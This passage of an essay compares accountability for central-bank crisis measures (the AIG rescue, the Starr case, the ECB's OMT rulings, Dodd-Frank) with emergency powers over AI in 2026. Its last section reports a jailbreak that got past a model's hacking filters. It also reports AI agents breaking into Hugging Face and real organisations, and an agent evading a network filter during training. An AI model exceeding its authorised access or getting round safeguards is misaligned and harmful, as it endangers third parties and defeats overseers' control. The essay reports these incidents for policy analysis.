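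American polls suggest something similar. Gallup asks whether people have confidence in the Fed's chair to do the right thing for the economy. In 2001, 74 percent had confidence in Alan Greenspan. Ben Bernanke's figure was 49 percent in 2009 and 39 percent in 2012, by which time borrowers had repaid nearly all the emergency loans. Jerome Powell's was 58 percent in April 2020, just after the Fed had begun lending more widely than in 2008, and 36 percent in 2023, after a burst of inflation. The question is about the chair rather than the Fed, and many respondents probably know little about emergency lending. Still, the pattern fits the idea that people reward central bankers for low inflation and steady jobs, but give them little credit for preventing disasters.

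### The disaster that did not happen

None of these studies measures the catastrophe that officials said they were preventing. Altavilla and colleagues base their forecast without the OMT on data from 1999 to 2012, when no country left the euro. Their model can estimate the economic losses from higher interest rates, but not those from a break-up. The AMLF study compares some funds with others during a panic that the Fed was already fighting, so it cannot show how far an unchecked panic would have spread.

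Lehman's failure is the closest thing to a case without a rescue. The crisis became much worse afterward, which supports the view that letting AIG fail too would have been terrible. But markets were already fragile when Lehman failed, and the Fed rescued AIG the next day, so nobody saw what a second failure would have done.

Share prices offer one more clue, because they reflect the risks investors saw. Suppose the 13 percent rise in European shares came entirely from removing the risk of a disaster. If investors expected that disaster to halve share prices, they must have put its probability at about 23 percent, and if they expected it to cut prices by only a quarter, at about 46 percent. We can't tell from share prices which they expected, and they may have been wrong about both the size of the disaster and its probability. Anyone judging whether the OMT was necessary, as Kreuder-Sonnen's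 test requires, would want to know both.

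## What courts, legislatures and auditors did afterwards

On 16 September 2008, Fed officials had less than a day to decide whether to demand most of AIG's shares in return for saving it. Years later, the judge reviewing that decision heard 36 witnesses, including Henry Paulson and Ben Bernanke, over 37 days and received more than 1,600 exhibits. Few crisis decisions have been reviewed so thoroughly, and even this review did not settle whether the Fed had acted lawfully.

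### The shareholders who sued over AIG

Starr International, a company controlled by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued the US government in 2011. About 275,000 other shareholders later joined the case. They argued mainly that section 13(3) did not allow the government to take a 79.9 percent stake in AIG.

In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. USA* (2015), Judge Thomas Wheeler of the US Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Federal Reserve had exceeded its legal authority in its rescue of AIG. The Federal Reserve Act gives the regional Reserve Banks the "incidental powers" they need for banking business, but Wheeler held that such powers can only help carry out what Congress has authorised. He also found that no law allowed the Fed to replace AIG's chief executive and run the company. AIG's directors had voted for the terms, but in his view their consent could not make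 up for the missing authority, and their only alternative was bankruptcy.

Because the government defended the stake as legal, Wheeler ordered it to hand over its internal legal advice, much of which the public had not seen in 2008. The day after the rescue, a lawyer at the firm advising the New York Fed had written that the government was "on thin ice and they know it", and had asked who was going to challenge it.

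Wheeler then awarded the shareholders nothing. He compared their position with bankruptcy, because AIG would have failed if the government had done nothing. Suppose AIG's shares would have been worth nothing in a bankruptcy and a total of 100 after the rescue. The old shareholders kept about a fifth of the company, so their shares would have been worth 20. That is 20 more than in a bankruptcy, but 80 less than if the Fed had made the same loan without taking shares.

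The Fed had no duty to lend, which supports Wheeler's decision to award no damages. But a rescue nearly always leaves a firm's owners better off than bankruptcy would, so the same reasoning would deny damages for almost any unlawful condition in an emergency loan. Wheeler acknowledged this, warning that the government could often ignore the statute's limits, "knowing that it will never be ordered to pay damages".

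In Brookings' *Starr v. United States ruling favors legality over expediency*, Philip Wallach called the decision a court's first decisive rebuke of the government's response to the crisis. The decision stood for less than two years. In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2017), three judges of the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that the shareholders had no right to bring the claim. The judges reasoned that when a company issues new shares too cheaply, the company suffers the loss, so only AIG could sue, and its board had already refused to.

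The appeal judges therefore cancelled Wheeler's finding without deciding whether taking the shares was lawful. One of them wrote separately that section 13(3) did not forbid it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018. The government had long since sold its AIG shares for a gain of at least $17.6 billion.

Starr could get to trial only because the Fed had treated AIG harshly. AIG paid 12 percent interest when Morgan Stanley and Citibank were paying about 3.5 percent, and no other borrower in the history of section 13(3) had to give up shares. When a central bank is too generous, hardly anyone has a reason to sue. JPMorgan had no reason to challenge the loan to Maiden Lane, the Fed's own company, and American courts generally reject suits over harms that the whole public shares, which would rule out most taxpayers. So judges never had to decide whether the Fed could legally lend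 to Maiden Lane to buy Bear Stearns's mortgages.

### Two courts and the ECB

Opponents of the OMT got into court more easily. More than 35,000 people, including the conservative politician Peter Gauweiler, complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. German voters can argue that an EU body that exceeds its powers deprives their vote of its effect, so they didn't have to show that they had lost money.

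In January 2014 the German judges indicated that they thought the ECB had exceeded its mandate, and asked the EU's Court of Justice for a ruling. Pedro Cruz Villalón, the Advocate General advising the court, recommended caution because courts lack the ECB's expertise. The European Court of Justice (2015) ruled on 16 June that the OMT was lawful monetary policy and not monetary financing. It said the ECB needed "broad discretion" over technical choices. *Gauweiler and the Outright Monetary Transactions Programme* (2015) notes that the ECB would still have to observe some safeguards. For instance, it must wait some time after a government issues a bond before buying it, so that investors cannot simply pass new bonds on to the ECB.

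The German judges accepted this a year later, provided the ECB kept to those limits, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints and Organstreit proceedings against the OMT programme* (2016). The Bundesbank could take part only if the ECB did not announce its purchases beforehand and bought only the bonds of countries that could still borrow from investors. In IMFS's *Volker Wieland* (2016), Wieland, a German economist who wanted the court to keep more distance from the EU ruling, points out that the court can bind only German institutions.

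The EU ruling came nearly three years after Draghi's speech. The judges were reviewing a plan that the ECB had published but never used. They also knew that investors were relying on it, and that a ruling against it could have brought back the panic.

The German conditions might still matter if the ECB ever uses the programme. One of them was that the ECB limit the volume of purchases from the outset, but Draghi's promise had worked because it had no stated limit. The ECB could perhaps set a limit and keep it secret. If it set no limit, the Bundesbank, which carries out roughly a quarter of the euro area's joint purchases, might have to stay out of the programme.

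The next dispute, over quantitative easing, was more serious. In December 2018 the Court of Justice upheld the ECB's 2015 programme in the Weiss case. On 5 May 2020 Germany's constitutional court refused to follow that ruling and declared, by seven votes to one, that both the ECB and the Court of Justice had acted ultra vires, or beyond their legal powers. The judges objected that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed the benefits of its purchases against the side effects on savers, pensions and house prices, and that the Court of Justice had barely checked. The Bundesbank would have to stop buying after three months unless the ECB showed that it had weighed these effects. The judges did not find that the ECB had financed governments.

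No EU institution could accept that one country's court had the last word on EU law, but the ECB found a way to satisfy the German judges without accepting that it had to obey them. Its Governing Council discussed the costs and benefits at its June meeting and published a summary. The Bundesbank passed further documents to the German government and parliament. In early July the parliament declared that the ECB had met the court's demand.

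The Bundesbank never stopped buying bonds. In April 2021 the German judges rejected a request to enforce their ruling more strictly. The European Commission began legal proceedings against Germany over the ruling that June and dropped them in December, after the German government promised to respect the primacy of EU law and do what it could to prevent another such ruling.

### Why judges can't supply the missing instructions

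*The ECB, the courts and the issue of democratic legitimacy after Weiss* (de Boer and van 't Klooster, 2020) argues that both courts had an impossible job. When governments designed the ECB in the early 1990s, they expected it to use a single tool, the interest rate, mainly to keep prices stable. If only one interest rate would keep prices stable at any given time, the ECB had little to decide. Voters' representatives had approved the aim in the treaty, and judges could uphold that decision by checking that the ECB stayed within its mandate.

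Since 2008 the ECB has faced choices that the treaty's drafters did not foresee. For example, if inflation is 0.5 percent, the target is 2 percent, and interest rates are near zero, the ECB can accept low inflation for several years, which would mean fewer jobs, or it can buy bonds, which will probably raise house prices and reduce the return on savings. The treaty makes price stability the goal but doesn't specify how much harm to savers is acceptable. De Boer and van 't Klooster call this an "authorization gap".

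Whether a court trusts the ECB, as the Court of Justice did, or weighs the savers' losses against the jobs itself, as the German ruling invited judges to do, the choice is made by unelected people, either bankers or judges. Gertrude Lübbe-Wolff, a German constitutional judge who dissented in 2014, called that role for judges "an anomaly of questionable democratic character". De Boer and van 't Klooster conclude that only elected institutions can fill the gap, and think governments and the EU's political bodies could give the ECB more guidance even under the existing treaties.

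This is persuasive about the choice itself, but courts can usefully demand reasons without making that choice. The German ruling led the ECB to explain its purchases more fully and prompted a national parliament to consider them, and in 2021 the ECB began regularly assessing proportionality in its policy decisions. These changes improved throughput legitimacy, but they gave voters in the other eighteen euro countries no more say than before, and the ECB would probably have reached the same conclusion however fully it had to explain itself.

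The argument is also weaker where the limit is clear. A judge can decide whether a power to lend includes a power to take shares without balancing jobs against savings. Courts are well suited to answer that question, which Starr raised, but the appeal judges left it open for reasons that had little to do with democracy.

### What Congress found out

Congress acted faster than the courts. In October 2008, less than three weeks after the AIG rescue, it required the Fed to report any new loan under section 13(3) to congressional committees within seven days. The reports had to include any shares or share options the Fed received in return. Congress therefore knew that the Fed was taking equity, but it didn't ban the practice. A defender of the AIG stake could call that acceptance, but it's about as weak a form of acceptance as Congress's silence over the Fed's repo loans.

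The public had to wait longer to learn who had borrowed from the Fed. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform of July 2010, ordered the Fed to publish its borrowers' names and the terms of their loans on 1 December that year. The Fed released details of more than 21,000 transactions, which showed that foreign banks and companies such as General Electric and Harley-Davidson had used its programmes. Bloomberg, the news company, had meanwhile sued for the records of the Fed's ordinary lending to banks. It won, and the Fed released them in March 2011. The ruling changed what the public knew more than it changed what the Fed could lawfully do.

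Dodd-Frank also ordered a one-time audit of the emergency programmes by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits public bodies for Congress. In July 2011, the GAO reported that it had found no significant flaws in the Fed's accounts and no systematic favouritism towards particular borrowers. It was more critical of how the Fed had handled conflicts of interest and contracts. The Fed had awarded most of its largest contracts without competition. The New York Fed had let William Dudley, a senior official who later became its president, keep his shares in AIG and General Electric while it was helping both companies. The Fed had also not fully documented why it let some securities dealers' London subsidiaries borrow. The GAO made seven recommendations, mostly about writing clearer rules before the next crisis.

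The GAO's audit listed about $16 trillion in loans, counting each renewal as a new loan. If a dealer borrowed $10 overnight and kept the loan going for 100 days by renewing it daily, the total rose by $1,000, although the dealer never owed more than $10. Critics of the Fed often cited the $16 trillion as the size of the bailout. After adjusting for the length of the loans, the GAO put the total at about $1.1 trillion.

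Congress had also limited what the auditors could assess. The Congressional Research Service notes that they could examine the Fed's accounts, controls, collateral policies and treatment of borrowers, but could not evaluate the economics of the programmes, so the audit could not show whether a loan had been a good idea.

### The new limits on emergency lending

Dodd-Frank's most important response to 2008 was to rewrite section 13(3). The Fed then had to write detailed rules to implement the new wording. Commenters complained that its first draft, in 2013, left terms such as "insolvency" and "broadly based" too vague, and the final version of December 2015 was much stricter.

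| Limit since 2010 | What the law or the Fed's rule requires | What it would have meant in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad eligibility | At least five firms must be able to borrow | No loan designed for AIG alone |
| Solvency | Borrowers must have kept up with their debts for 90 days, and the Fed may not lend to a healthy firm in order to save a failing one | No loan to JPMorgan to keep Bear Stearns open |
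| Asset purchases | No programme may take assets off the books of a single firm | No Maiden Lane |
| Collateral | It must be good enough to protect taxpayers from losses | Still a matter of judgement |
| Treasury approval | The Treasury secretary must approve every programme | Paulson's support would have been a legal requirement |
| Duration | Lending ends within a year unless five governors and the Treasury secretary extend it | The Fed could not have extended its programmes alone |
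| Reports | Congress's committees receive details within seven days and updates every 30 days | Earlier scrutiny of the loans for Bear Stearns |

These limits corrected much of what critics had objected to. Congress also created a procedure for winding up a large failing financial firm, which the government had lacked when Lehman collapsed. Bernanke thought this made the power to rescue single firms unnecessary. But nobody had tried it by 2010, and Walker's case for restoring the power rests partly on doubts that the procedure would work in a panic.

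Congress left the question in Starr unanswered. The Fed's 2015 rule, adopted six months after Wheeler's ruling, lets it charge borrowers fees "or other consideration" to compensate taxpayers, and that phrase might cover shares.

### The European Parliament's weaker hand

The European Parliament holds regular hearings with the ECB, sends it written questions and votes on a resolution about its annual report. It cannot cut the bank's budget or give it instructions. Governments must ask for the Parliament's opinion before they appoint anyone to the ECB's executive board, but they can ignore the answer. In October 2012 the Parliament voted against Yves Mersch because the board would have no women, and the governments appointed him a month later.

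An ECB president also serves a single eight-year term, and so cannot be denied a second one for displeasing voters. The Fed's chair serves four-year terms and needs the Senate's approval for each. In January 2010 the Senate confirmed Bernanke for a second term by 70 votes to 30, the most votes against a Fed chair up to that time.

The EU's auditors may examine only how efficiently the ECB manages itself. National parliaments have even less access. When the Irish parliament held an inquiry in 2015 into the country's banking crisis, Jean-Claude Trichet declined to testify formally because the ECB considers itself answerable to the European Parliament. Instead, he took questions from the inquiry's members at a public event in Dublin. The inquiry's report criticised the ECB's part in making Irish taxpayers liable for bank debts, but it had no legal effect.

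Legislators have one stronger power that they have not used to restrain the ECB. The Parliament and the member states' ministers can amend some articles of the bank's statute by ordinary EU legislation, including Article 18 on market purchases, if the Commission proposes it or the ECB itself recommends it. Scharpf's claim that correcting the ECB requires every country's consent is therefore slightly too strong, although changing the bank's aims or independence would take a treaty amendment.

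The European Parliament gained more say over the ECB when it bargained for it. In 2013, when governments wanted the ECB to supervise large banks as well, the Parliament won a veto over who heads that supervision. This suggests that the best time to demand accountability is when a central bank is about to receive new powers.

### The test of March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, the sixteenth largest in the United States, lost about a quarter of its deposits on Thursday 9 March 2023, and regulators closed it the next morning. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures up to $250,000 for each depositor, but more than 90 percent of the bank's deposits were above that limit. Many belonged to young technology companies that needed the money to pay their staff.

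By Sunday evening the government had announced two measures under different laws. One protected the depositors of Silicon Valley Bank and of Signature Bank, which had also failed. The other offered Fed loans to all the remaining banks.

The law normally requires the FDIC to deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. A company with $1 million on deposit would have received $250,000 at once and waited to see how much of the rest the FDIC could recover. The law allows an exception if the least costly approach would have "serious adverse effects" on the economy or financial stability. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Fed's governors must recommend the exception, and the Treasury secretary must agree after consulting the president. Both boards and the secretary approved the exception, and on Monday such a company could withdraw the full $1 million.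 The FDIC charged the cost, roughly $16 billion, mainly to large banks.

Dodd-Frank had narrowed this exception too. In 2008 the FDIC could use it to help a bank that was still open, but since 2010 the bank must already have failed. The reform worked insofar as Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders lost their investment, its managers lost their jobs, and an elected president was involved in the decision. But a few officials still decided over a weekend to ignore a limit that Congress had set, because they expected serious harm. Menon, a law student at the University of Virginia, objects that the statute doesn't say how severe the harm must be.

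The Fed set up its new programme under section 13(3), and it met the clearest of the 2010 limits. It was open to every sound bank, the Treasury secretary approved it, and the Fed stopped making new loans after a year. The rule that collateral must protect taxpayers left more room for judgement, and the Fed's reading of it was contested. If rising interest rates had reduced the market price of a government bond from its face value of $100 to $85, the Fed would still lend a bank the full $100 against it. If the bank then failed, the bond might not cover the loan, although the Fed could claim the shortfall from the bank's other assets and the Treasury had pledged $25 billion against losses.

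The interest rate on the loans was also generous. Under its own rule, the Fed should charge a penalty rate, one higher than borrowers would pay in normal times. By late 2023 banks could borrow from the programme for less than the Fed was paying them on their deposits, so some borrowed money and left it on deposit at the Fed for a profit. The Fed raised the lending rate in January 2024.

The new limits on section 13(3) lending therefore worked best where they specified a person or a number. The Fed could not save Silicon Valley Bank, but it could decide for itself what counted as good collateral. The most controversial part of the rescue relied on a different statute, so tightening section 13(3) further would not have prevented it.

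### Stricter judges, clearer laws or more lawsuits

For forty years, American courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright*, a 2024 case about fishing regulations, the Supreme Court told judges to interpret such statutes themselves. Samer Saffarini welcomes the change in a 2025 note for the Virginia Law Review's online edition. He argues that officials who expect a judge to check whether an emergency really exists will be slower to "cry wolf", and that banks will take fewer risks if they can't count on a rescue.

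The "thin ice" email supports him because it suggests that the government's lawyers doubted the legality of the AIG stake and were reassured that nobody would sue. The Starr ruling helps him much less because it has had no legal force since 2017. Stricter judges may also change little where a statute openly leaves the decision to officials, as section 13(3) did by requiring security "to the satisfaction" of the Reserve Bank.

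Menon (2026), in *Clarity Before Crisis*, replies to Saffarini that the threat of a lawsuit will also deter officials who are right to act. Judges rule after the panic is over, and a central bank that might lose in court could delay or choose a weaker measure with a safer legal basis. He is particularly worried by a recent doctrine under which agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic importance. Courts apply it based on the size of the measure, whether or not the emergency is real, so any measure big enough to stop a financial panic will look suspicious.

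Officials said legal doubts kept them from lending to Lehman. If that is true, those doubts contributed to a disaster, which also supports Menon's argument. Ball's evidence makes the explanation doubtful, but legal doubts could still prevent a needed rescue. Even Saffarini accepts that financial regulators need some deference in an emergency.

Menon would rather have Congress define the triggers, scope and duration of emergency powers in advance. He points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the civilian distribution of a material only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the need cannot be met otherwise without serious disruption. He also draws on the Stafford Act on disaster relief, which lists events such as hurricanes, earthquakes and droughts. Congress could similarly list the financial events that justify emergency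 lending. Officials who met the conditions could then act quickly, confident that they were within the law.

The Stafford Act is a less reassuring model than he suggests. Its list of disasters does not mention pandemics, yet in 2020 Donald Trump used it to declare a major disaster in all fifty states because of Covid-19. Few people objected, since the help was welcome. But if a list of hurricanes and mudslides can be stretched that far, a list of financial events probably can too. Panics are also harder to define than storms. Suppose the law allowed emergency loans once money market funds had lost 10 percent of their deposits in a week. The Fed could not lend at 8 percent, when a smaller loan might have been enough.

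Rules on scope and duration look more promising. The ban on single-firm loans and the one-year limit have held so far, and officials can tell whether they are complying without having to judge whether there is a panic. Menon admits his approach would reduce flexibility somewhat. It would work better alongside Tucker's fifth design rule, under which legislators would settle beforehand what happens when the powers they have granted run out.

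Clear limits still need someone to enforce them. In *Sue the Fed*, Verret, a law professor who had overseen the Fed for a congressional committee, argues that the 2010 limits have neither constrained the Fed nor proved enforceable. He notes that in 2020 the Fed charged securities dealers 0.25 percent, the same rate it charged ordinary banks, despite its rule on penalty rates. That spring, Congress suspended legal limits on the FDIC and the Treasury but not those on the Fed. Verret suspects that the Fed did not ask for relief because it considered its limits toothless.

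Verret partly accepts a more favourable explanation, that the Fed may not have needed relief from the limits because they allowed broad lending and ruled out only the rescue of single firms, which it did not attempt. Companies that wanted individual help had to go to Congress, and the conditions were strict enough that Boeing initially declined the money.

Verret proposes letting private parties sue the Fed when it breaks the limits on lending to firms that are not banks. This would address the gap that Starr exposed, because the law would define who may sue. A taxpayer or a competitor might then challenge a loan that was too generous. But such suits would revive Posner's worry about promises that a court might cancel. Congress would also have to decide what a successful plaintiff receives, because a rescued firm could win and still get nothing if courts kept comparing every rescue with bankruptcy.

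A narrower right to sue might keep most of the benefit. Congress could let outsiders ask a court to declare whether the lending was lawful, but only after it had stopped, and the court couldn't cancel loans or award money. Officials would know that a ruling was coming, investors could still rely on the promise, and the next Fed chair would know what the law allows. Such a ruling wouldn't deter an official who cared only about the present crisis, but Americans would at least have learned from it whether their government could lawfully take most of AIG.

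### Who paid a price

The main reviews differed more in what they could change than in how much they could see.

| Review | Delay after the decision | What the reviewers could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank limits, July 2010 | Under 2 years | Testimony and the Fed's reports | Corrected: single-firm loans ended |
| Publication of the Fed's loans, December 2010 | About 2 years | Borrowers, amounts and terms | Recorded |
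| GAO audit, July 2011 | Under 3 years | Internal records, but not the economic case | Recorded, with some corrections to procedure |
| Starr trial, June 2015 | Nearly 7 years | Testimony, emails and legal advice | Recorded: no damages, and the finding did not survive |
| EU ruling on the OMT, June 2015 | Nearly 3 years | The terms of an unused programme | Approved, with conditions on future use |
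| German ruling on QE, May 2020 | 5 years | Published decisions and reasons | Corrected the reasoning, not the purchases |

None of the courts, legislatures or auditors punished an official. The closest thing to a punishment was the resignation of Stephen Friedman, who chaired the New York Fed's board while also serving as a director of Goldman Sachs. He resigned in May 2009 after The Wall Street Journal reported that he had bought Goldman shares during the crisis. He had made none of the disputed decisions.

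Punishing officials who had acted openly on a plausible reading of the law would have been hard to justify, but it is regrettable that nobody gave them a clear verdict. In 1857, by contrast, Parliament stated within weeks that the Bank of England had broken the limit, and forgave the breach. Congress banned loans like the one to AIG without saying whether the original had been legal. The ECB's letters got even less attention, since no court ruled on whether Trichet could make such demands of Ireland, Italy and Spain.

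## Who could act in an AI emergency, and with what authority

In an AI emergency, an AI system threatens grave harm too soon for ordinary lawmaking to respond. At the start of December 2026, the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, had no law written for such an emergency. When its government decided in June that a new AI model was dangerous, it used an export law. AI companies made most of the year's other emergency decisions themselves.

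### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters that block requests for help with hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners to use in defending computer systems.

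Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past such filters. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also competes with it. Rasser (2026), a technology policy specialist, writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about a day later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June.

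The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. That covered a customer in Paris, a French student on a visa in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's case as David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described it. Sacks said the jailbreak could make Fable 5 work as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company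 said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known.

Anthropic went through Amazon's report with the government over the next two weeks. The company says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including some from its competitors, could find the same flaws. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, found the company's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

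Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. But anybody with the report could test its claim about weaker models, and the government did not publish a test that contradicted it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time that officials had not made public the order, their reasons, or the legal basis. Six weeks later, Rasser still found no public written record and no sign of independent validation.

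On 26 June Lutnick let some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the option to reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not keep these commitments. Less than a month earlier, the president had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing before release and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

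### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick had sent an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department had used such letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never to cut off foreigners everywhere from an AI model.

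Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. That regulation is a poor fit for the order because the order also shut out Canadians and Danes.

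Both grounds require that something be exported. When a user in Toronto types a question to Fable 5, the model runs on the provider's servers, and the user receives only the answer, not the model's weights, the billions of numbers needed to run a copy. American law also treats "releasing" technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests its members thought the department lacked this power.

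The department's best reply is that access gradually gives the technology away through distillation, in which a foreign laboratory sends a model vast numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the export rules do not count potential access as a release. The rules also let companies share a program's machine-readable code with foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original from it.

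Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests that, alternatively, an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled "technology". But this would justify blocking only the dangerous answers, unless Anthropic's filters were too weak to block them, which was what the two sides disputed. He called the legal framework plausible on its face, though he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter and had to guess at its grounds.

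Applying the order to foreign employees who could handle the weights looks like a new use of a fairly clear power. But applying it to ordinary customers relied on a reading of that power that was contested at best and contradicted the department's own past advice.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, it called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because a small firm that fell behind its competitors could never catch up. Legion argued that the order went beyond what any statute allowed and, citing the doctrine that worried Menon, that decisions this large need clear permission from Congress.

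The Export Control Reform Act would also have made it harder for Legion to win in court, because it exempts most of the department's decisions from the statute under which American courts ordinarily review agencies. A challenger has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that it weighed the evidence badly.

The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion had withdrawn its claims. As a result, no judge has decided whether the order was lawful. American courts can sometimes rule on a measure that has ended if it is likely to recur and too short-lived to review in time, but a party has to continue the case. Legion had little reason to pay for that once it had its model back.

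Anthropic complied with the order and thanked the administration for working to resolve it. It was already suing over a separate matter, the Pentagon's decision in early 2026 to label the company a supply chain risk. That decision followed a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the measures against Anthropic were unlawful retaliation, as FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports. In September a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case, and Anthropic has asked it to reconsider.

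These rulings do not settle whether the June order was also retaliation. Lin cited the government's continuing talks with Anthropic about working together on Mythos as evidence that officials did not really consider the company a saboteur, but that evidence concerned the Pentagon's label, not the jailbreak. Still, the feud gave outsiders a reason to doubt officials' motives, which they could not check because of the secrecy. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that the government singled out a disfavoured company on the word of a third party, without notice or published criteria.

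This decision came from a department of an elected government, unlike the Fed's and the ECB's. The president can dismiss Lutnick and answers to voters, so Paul Tucker's objection to unelected officials widening their own powers has much less force here. Voters knew whom to hold responsible, but they didn't have the evidence to judge whether switching off a product with hundreds of millions of users had been sensible.

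The government also got a company to restrict a model without ordering it to. In late June OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners because officials had asked it to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". After seeing what happened to Anthropic, a company may find such a request hard to refuse. Because there is no order, a customer who objects would struggle to find a government decision to challenge in court.

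### Pauses that the companies chose

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI said it then put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

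On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a pause on other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Days later Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

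In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The company wrote in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

None of these decisions needed legal authority, since a company may always decline to train or sell a model. The companies also made the decision to resume, which matters more to everyone else than the decision to stop. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

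Some people inside the AI companies can overrule management. At OpenAI, a safety committee of the non-profit parent's board can stop a release, under commitments the company made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025. At Anthropic, a trust whose members hold no shares can choose most of the directors. Outsiders have less power. Companies must report certain serious incidents to California's emergency office, but the reporting law does not let the state order a pause or decide when one may end. The Federal Trade Commission and a Senate committee chairman opened investigations in 2026, which can uncover what happened without settling when a company should restart.

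Anthropic and OpenAI also promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside them, which would help those evaluators check whether a pause had fixed anything. But the companies can withdraw such promises. In February Anthropic had dropped a pledge to halt development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, partly because competitors might continue theirs. A pause by one company does nothing about a dangerous model at another, and a company that fears losing its lead has a reason to end its pause early.

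### The powers that exist and the powers on offer

The European Union has the most developed legal power over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and request that the developer reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This process is better suited to a danger that develops over months than to one that develops over a weekend. The Act generally does not cover models that a company uses only internally.

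China's cabinet, the State Council, added AI to the risks in its national emergency plan in 2025. Existing laws let governments take control in an emergency and, with the State Council's approval, restrict network traffic in an affected area. Chinese officials could probably act faster than anyone else in the table below. Their decisions must be proportionate, and they must report afterwards to the standing committee of the people's congress at their level. But the Communist Party controls both the officials and the legislators who receive the report.

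Two American bills, both introduced in the House on 23 July, would let the federal government shut down AI models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give this power to the Department of Homeland Security. The FRONTIER Act would give it to the commerce secretary. Rasser instead wants a new agency with its own funding and fixed terms for its leaders.

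| Power | Who decides | On what finding | Time limits and review | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Commerce Department | Risk to national security, or of use by certain foreign military-intelligence services | No fixed end date, and narrow court review | Used in June, lifted after 18 days |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | For risk-reduction measures, serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation | No fixed end date; EU courts can review | Enforceable since August |
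| China's emergency and cybersecurity laws | State Council and local governments | An emergency or a threat to national security or public order | Temporary measures, with a report to legislators afterwards | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS | A covered incident, outside structured testing | DHS must first consult Commerce and intelligence officials | In a House committee |
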